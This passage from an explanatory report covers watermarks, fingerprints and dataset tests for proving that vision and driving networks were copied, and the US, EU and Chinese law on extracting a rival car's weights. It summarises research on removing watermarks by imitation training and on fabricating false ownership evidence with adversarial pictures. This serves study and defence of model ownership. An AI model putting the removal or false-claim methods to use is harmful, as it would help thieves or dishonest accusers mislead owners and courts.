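Adi and colleagues tried to remove their own mark by training the network further with as much data as its owner had used. Networks trained on the triggers from the start kept most of them. When the researchers retrained two marked networks on a different image collection, 72% of the triggers still worked in one and 62% in the other, but the researchers had to restore the original last layer to test them.

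Lukas, Jiang and colleagues later tested 11 kinds of watermark, including those of Uchida and Adi, in *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (2021). None withstood every attack, and combined attacks removed them all. Removal lowered the network's accuracy by less than one percentage point on small pictures and by at most three points on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

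Training a new network to imitate the original is an effective way to remove a trigger mark, because the original's answers to ordinary pictures may reveal nothing about the secret labels. Lukas and colleagues found that a thief who started from a network trained for another task needed only about 5,000 unlabelled small pictures, versus 20,000 when starting from scratch. This took 25 to 40% of the original training time.

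A thief who wants to remove a mark has to spend this effort without knowing which kind of mark the network contains. He can't check the result because he doesn't have the secret pictures. A seller of cheap drones may not bother, but a carmaker that expects a lawsuit has the data and computers to try.

Several newer designs aim to make the mark carry over to networks that imitate the original. *ComMark* (2025) tests one such design on traffic-sign classifiers against three kinds of imitation. In *RandMark*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) put a mark into a large vision network's internal description of chosen pictures. They report that the mark stays detectable in functional copies and seldom appears in unrelated networks. The designers' own tests aren't enough to establish how robust these marks are, since many of the marks that Lukas and colleagues removed had also passed such tests.

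### Marks for object detectors

Object detectors offer another place for a mark, because their answers include the size of each box. Koda and Morikawa (2024), in *Bounding-box Watermarking*, slightly enlarge the boxes around one narrow group of objects, such as compact cars. An imitator trained on these answers learns the same habit. The expert then compares box sizes between the suspect and the original:

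S = average size ratio for the marked group ÷ average size ratio for all other objects

An unrelated network scores about 1. For pedestrians, the typical ratio among imitators was 1.093 for the marked group and 1.021 for the rest, and dividing the first by the second gives a score of about 1.07. A difference this small is convincing only when measured over many objects.

For each setting, the researchers trained 30 imitators and 30 unrelated networks. Each percentage below is the chance that a randomly chosen imitator scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated network, so 50% is no better than guessing. In the last column, the thief detects and discards 80% of the enlarged boxes.

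| Pictures | Share of objects marked | Enlargement | Ordinary imitator | Imitator who filters boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 3% | 20% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Traffic signs and lights | 3% | 20% | 100% | 62.4% |
| Pedestrians | 5% | 20% | 99.9% | 87.1% |

Pruning and further training did not remove the mark without ruining the detector. The mark also carried over to an imitating model with a different architecture when the models detected everyday objects or traffic signs. It did not carry over for pedestrians, which the imitating model was nearly useless at detecting.

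Koda and Morikawa designed the method for an online service. In a car, enlarged boxes could affect driving. If the driving program estimates distance from the height of a box, a 5% enlargement makes a car 40 metres away seem 38 metres away, and a 20% enlargement makes it seem 33 metres away. The maker could have the driving program correct the boxes, but a thief who controls that program could copy the correction. The method also runs a second network on every detected object to decide whether it belongs to the marked group, which takes time a car may not have.

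### Marks for driving networks and single cars

An end-to-end driving network outputs a path instead of labels, so a watermark that made it choose an odd path on a secret signal would be dangerous. Similar behaviour is also weak evidence of copying, since any two good networks stop at a red light. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems for networks that control robot arms. Its method embeds an invisible message in the training pictures. To test a suspect network, an examiner replaces the part that passes image features to the language model and the part that produces movements. The replacement for the movement part outputs the probability that the network carries the mark, and the robot doesn't move during the test.

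Sun and colleagues report that the mark remained detectable after further training. They tested the method only on robot arms, but it might also work on driving networks, since Alpamayo-R1 has similar parts. The test requires the owner of the suspected network to give access to its internal parts. Because the replacement parts have to fit the network, the test is better suited to a retrained copy than to an imitator with a different design.

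A maker might also want to know which car a copy came from. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) describes a method that gives each distributed copy its own 10-bit signature. Ten bits distinguish 1,024 copies, but a million cars would need at least 20 bits. Oesch and colleagues note that such marks must withstand a thief who compares several copies, since the differences show where the signatures are. The maker would also need to send a different file to every car and make sure that each car still drives safely.

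A mark cannot help an owner prove copying if the thief never shows the copy to anyone. For example, an army could use a stolen detector to test camouflage in its own laboratory, where the owner could not examine it.

### Fingerprints and tests of the training data

A fingerprint is a natural trait of a network that lets its owner recognise a copy, so it also works for networks already on the road. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one method. The owner trains some imitators of the network and some unrelated networks. The owner then searches for slightly altered pictures that the original and its imitators misread in the same way, but the unrelated networks don't.

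An owner can also test for signs that a rival trained on its recordings. *HoneyImage* (Zhu, Han and Yang, 2025) makes invisible changes to a few difficult pictures so that a network trained on them can be recognised. PointNCBW, a method described in the survey *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), does something similar for point clouds, the usual form of lidar data. The owner has to add such marks before the theft.

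Dataset inference does not require a watermark. A network tends to be more certain about examples it was trained on, so the owner compares the suspect network's certainty on the owner's private training recordings with its certainty on public ones. For a driving network, both sets should show similar roads through similar cameras. Otherwise, the suspect might be more certain about the private recordings only because they are easier.

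Such a test can give an extremely small probability and still be wrong. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) applied a watermark test to networks that had not been trained on the marked collection. For one trained on photographs of dogs, the test gave a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁹ of getting such a result by chance. This was a false positive, because the test relied on a wrong assumption about how unmarked networks behave.

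### False claims of ownership

A dishonest owner can also fabricate evidence. Liu and colleagues created pictures that fool most networks trained for the same task, registered them with a date, and later presented them as proof that someone else's network was stolen. The accuser needs no access to the victim's network, which may not exist yet when he registers the pictures.

In the attack on Adi's scheme, an innocent network with a different architecture and different training data had a match rate of 94.3%, above the typical threshold of 29% for small pictures. The attack also worked against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, which had a match rate of 68.4% against a threshold of 42.4%. All six schemes that Liu and colleagues tested failed at typical thresholds. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports the same weakness in other fingerprints and proposes one designed to resist it.

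A court can guard against this by having its expert run the accuser's pictures on several unrelated networks. Pictures that fool the accused network only because they fool all networks would fool these too. For driving networks, though, the expert would need comparable networks from companies that have no interest in sharing them.

### Examining a network locked inside a rival's car

If the rival encrypts its weights, an owner who suspects copying can still test the rival's car from the outside. The owner can buy the car, stage scenes that the original detector misreads in unusual ways, and film the display. If the rival's car also shows a particular kind of rubbish bin as a cyclist, and other makers' cars don't, the owner has grounds for suspicion. A display that leaves out most details may not show enough to prove copying. Breaking into the rival's computer would give better evidence, but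 could expose the owner to the same kinds of legal claims it wants to bring against the rival.

A lawsuit is a safer way to get access to the suspected copy. Rule 34 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party ask to inspect, copy and test material that the other side controls, and a judge can restrict who sees it. The owner first needs a plausible case. For claims under California's trade secret law, the owner must also identify the secret with reasonable particularity before demanding evidence about it. Procedures in Europe vary by country. The EU Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 lets judges limit access to secret evidence, but at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers must be able to see it.

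An independent expert could compare both networks without giving either company the other's weights. The expert must check that the rival has supplied the network it sells. One way is to copy the encrypted file from a car bought at a dealer and have the rival encrypt the supplied weights with the same key and settings. If the two encrypted files match, the supplied weights are the ones in the car.

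### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU Trade Secrets Directive has nearly the same test. Encrypted weights with restricted access should meet it. A maker that ships its weights unencrypted, as Tesla did in its earlier computers, has a weaker case, because every buyer can read the file. If someone publishes the weights and they become widely known, they are no longer a trade secret.

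Both laws allow reverse engineering. The US act doesn't count it as an "improper means" of obtaining a secret. The directive permits anyone to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is on the market or lawfully in their possession, unless a valid legal duty restricts them. China's Supreme People's Court adopted a similar rule in 2020. An engineer who takes files from his employer, as in the Valeo case, can't use this defence.

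The answer is less clear if a rival breaks encryption. The rival can argue that opening a car it owns is ordinary reverse engineering. The maker can reply that the US act protects only lawful means, which don't include breaking encryption in violation of another law. Courts have not yet settled this question for neural network weights.

In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A US appeals court held that collecting so many automatically might be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A carmaker could make a similar argument against a rival that copied its network by sending it millions of automated queries and recording the outputs. The rival would answer that it queried its own car, not someone else's server.

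Chinese courts have applied the law against unfair competition to a dispute over copied weights. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, against the maker of a camera app. The app's network for turning photographs into comics closely matched Douyin's in structure and parameters. Douyin could examine the network far more easily in a phone app than it could have in a locked car.

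### Contracts and bans on breaking locks

A maker can forbid reverse engineering in its software licence, and US courts have often enforced such terms. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), an appeals court upheld a ban that went beyond what copyright law prohibits. But a contract binds only those who accept it, and someone who buys a computer from a scrap dealer, as the Berlin researchers did, may never have accepted the licence. In the EU, the Software Directive of 2009 overrides terms that forbid a lawful user to study how a program works during normal use, or to decompile it when this is indispensable for making another program work with it.

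The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Breaking the encryption could therefore be illegal even if trade secret law would allow the reverse engineering. The owner can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing instead of proving its losses, and doing it deliberately and for commercial gain can be a crime.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions. The set that took effect in October 2024 includes these:

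- Owners of cars and other land vehicles, and people working for them, may bypass locks on vehicle software where this is necessary for diagnosis, repair or lawful modification.
- They may also do so to obtain the vehicle's operational data.
- Researchers may bypass locks on lawfully acquired devices solely for good-faith security research, in an environment designed to avoid harm.

These exemptions could protect a mechanic, or a team like the one in Berlin if it worked in the United States. They don't cover a rival that extracts weights to build a competing product. They lift the ban on breaking a lock, but not the separate ban on selling tools to do so.

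The American ban also has limits. It protects only copyrighted works, and weights may not be copyrighted. A maker can still rely on the ban if the same encryption also protects ordinary programs. Courts disagree about whether breaking a digital lock must be connected with copyright infringement to be illegal. The Federal Circuit required a connection in 2004, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in 2010.

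In the EU, the Copyright Directive of 2001 generally bans bypassing locks, while the Software Directive has a narrower rule for programs. The narrower rule applies only to people who distribute tools for breaking locks, or possess them for commercial purposes, and only if the tools have no other purpose. Ordinary laboratory equipment for disturbing a chip's voltage has many uses, so this rule may not cover it. A maker's claim therefore depends partly on whether a court treats the weights as a program, another kind of protected work, or neither.

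### Copyright in weights and rights in recordings

US copyright requires human authorship and some creativity. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, but an automatic calculation sets the weights, and nobody picks any of the 10 billion numbers as a creative choice. Spending money on the weights doesn't create copyright either, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that effort alone is not enough. An owner could argue that the weights express its engineers' creative choices, or that they are part of a program. Neither US nor EU legislation settles the question, so copyright in weights is a doubtful basis for a lawsuit. Copyright protects the programs around the network much more clearly.

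A single recording may also lack copyright if a fixed camera made it automatically. Copyright can protect the creative selection or arrangement of a collection, and it can protect written labelling rules as text. The EU has a separate database right for makers who invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents. It protects them against the extraction of a substantial part of those contents for 15 years. Only people and companies based in the EU qualify. The EU's top court has ruled that investment in creating data, as opposed to collecting it, does not count, and lawyers can argue about whether a camera creates data or collects it.

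The EU Data Act largely rules out the database right for recordings from customers' cars. Since September 2025, that right has not applied to data generated by connected products within the act's scope. Carmakers therefore have to rely on secrecy and contracts to protect these recordings. The act also gives users access to some of their product's data, but forbids them to use it to develop a competing product.

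If a rival trains a network on stolen recordings, their owner might claim that the network is itself a copy of them. Two courts reached different results on this kind of argument in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the training pictures. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that the models could reproduce. A perception network that outputs boxes or paths can't normally reproduce its training pictures, so the London reasoning fits it better.

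### What vehicle cybersecurity rules protect

UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to run a certified system for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. Before selling a new type of vehicle, the carmaker must assess that type's risks and show the approval authority how it has dealt with them. It must then monitor attacks and report at least once a year. The rule has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. It doesn't apply in the United States or to drones.

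The regulation mainly protects vehicles and their functions, but its list of threats includes the extraction of proprietary software ("product piracy") and of cryptographic keys. The carmaker has to consider both and protect against the risks it finds. The regulation doesn't specifically mention neural network weights or require them to be encrypted while the network runs, so a car can presumably gain approval even if a well-equipped laboratory could read its weights.

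ISO/SAE 21434, a standard from 2021, describes how to do this work, from the first design to the end of support. Engineers list what could go wrong and how an attacker could cause it, and estimate how feasible each attack is. They have to rate the harm to road users in four categories: safety, money, operation of the vehicle and privacy. These don't cover a maker's loss of a trade secret, although a company can add its own categories. Theft of the weights could still matter for safety if it helps an attacker find road markings that mislead the car.

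Neither document gives a maker the right to sue a thief. Compliance can help the maker show a court that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. The risk assessment can show when the maker first knew of a weakness, which could also hurt its case if it knew that outsiders could extract the key and did nothing.

### A rival that buys a car and trains an imitator

Suppose a carmaker buys a competitor's car, breaks its encryption and extracts the weights. It then runs the stolen network on its own road recordings and trains a new network on the outputs. The new network has different weights and runs on a different chip.

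| Claim | How well it holds | What the owner has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Good if the rival accepted a valid ban | The accepted terms and the extraction |
| Breaking a technical lock | Fairly good in the US, less certain in the EU | That the rival bypassed the encryption, and that it protected a copyrighted work |
| Trade secret | Doubtful | Secrecy measures, an unlawful method, and use of the secret in the new network |
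| Copyright in the weights | Doubtful for the extracted file, weak for the new network | Human creativity in the weights, and copying |
| Rights in the recordings | Poor, since the rival used its own | That the rival also took the owner's recordings |

A successful trade secret claim can cover the new network even though none of its weights match. The EU trade secrets directive covers goods that benefit significantly from an unlawfully obtained secret. A claim for breach of contract or for breaking a digital lock may bring only damages for the extraction, which would be worth far less than stopping sales of the rival's cars.

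An inherited watermark can show that the rival's network learned from the owner's, but not how the rival got the training data. The rival could have extracted the weights, read the outputs from the car's main computer or filmed the display on public roads, and the same watermark might appear in each case. To show which happened, the owner needs laboratory notes, messages, a car computer that the rival opened or a witness. If the rival only filmed the display of a car it had bought, it broke no encryption, and the owner may have no good claim unless the rival had agreed not to film.
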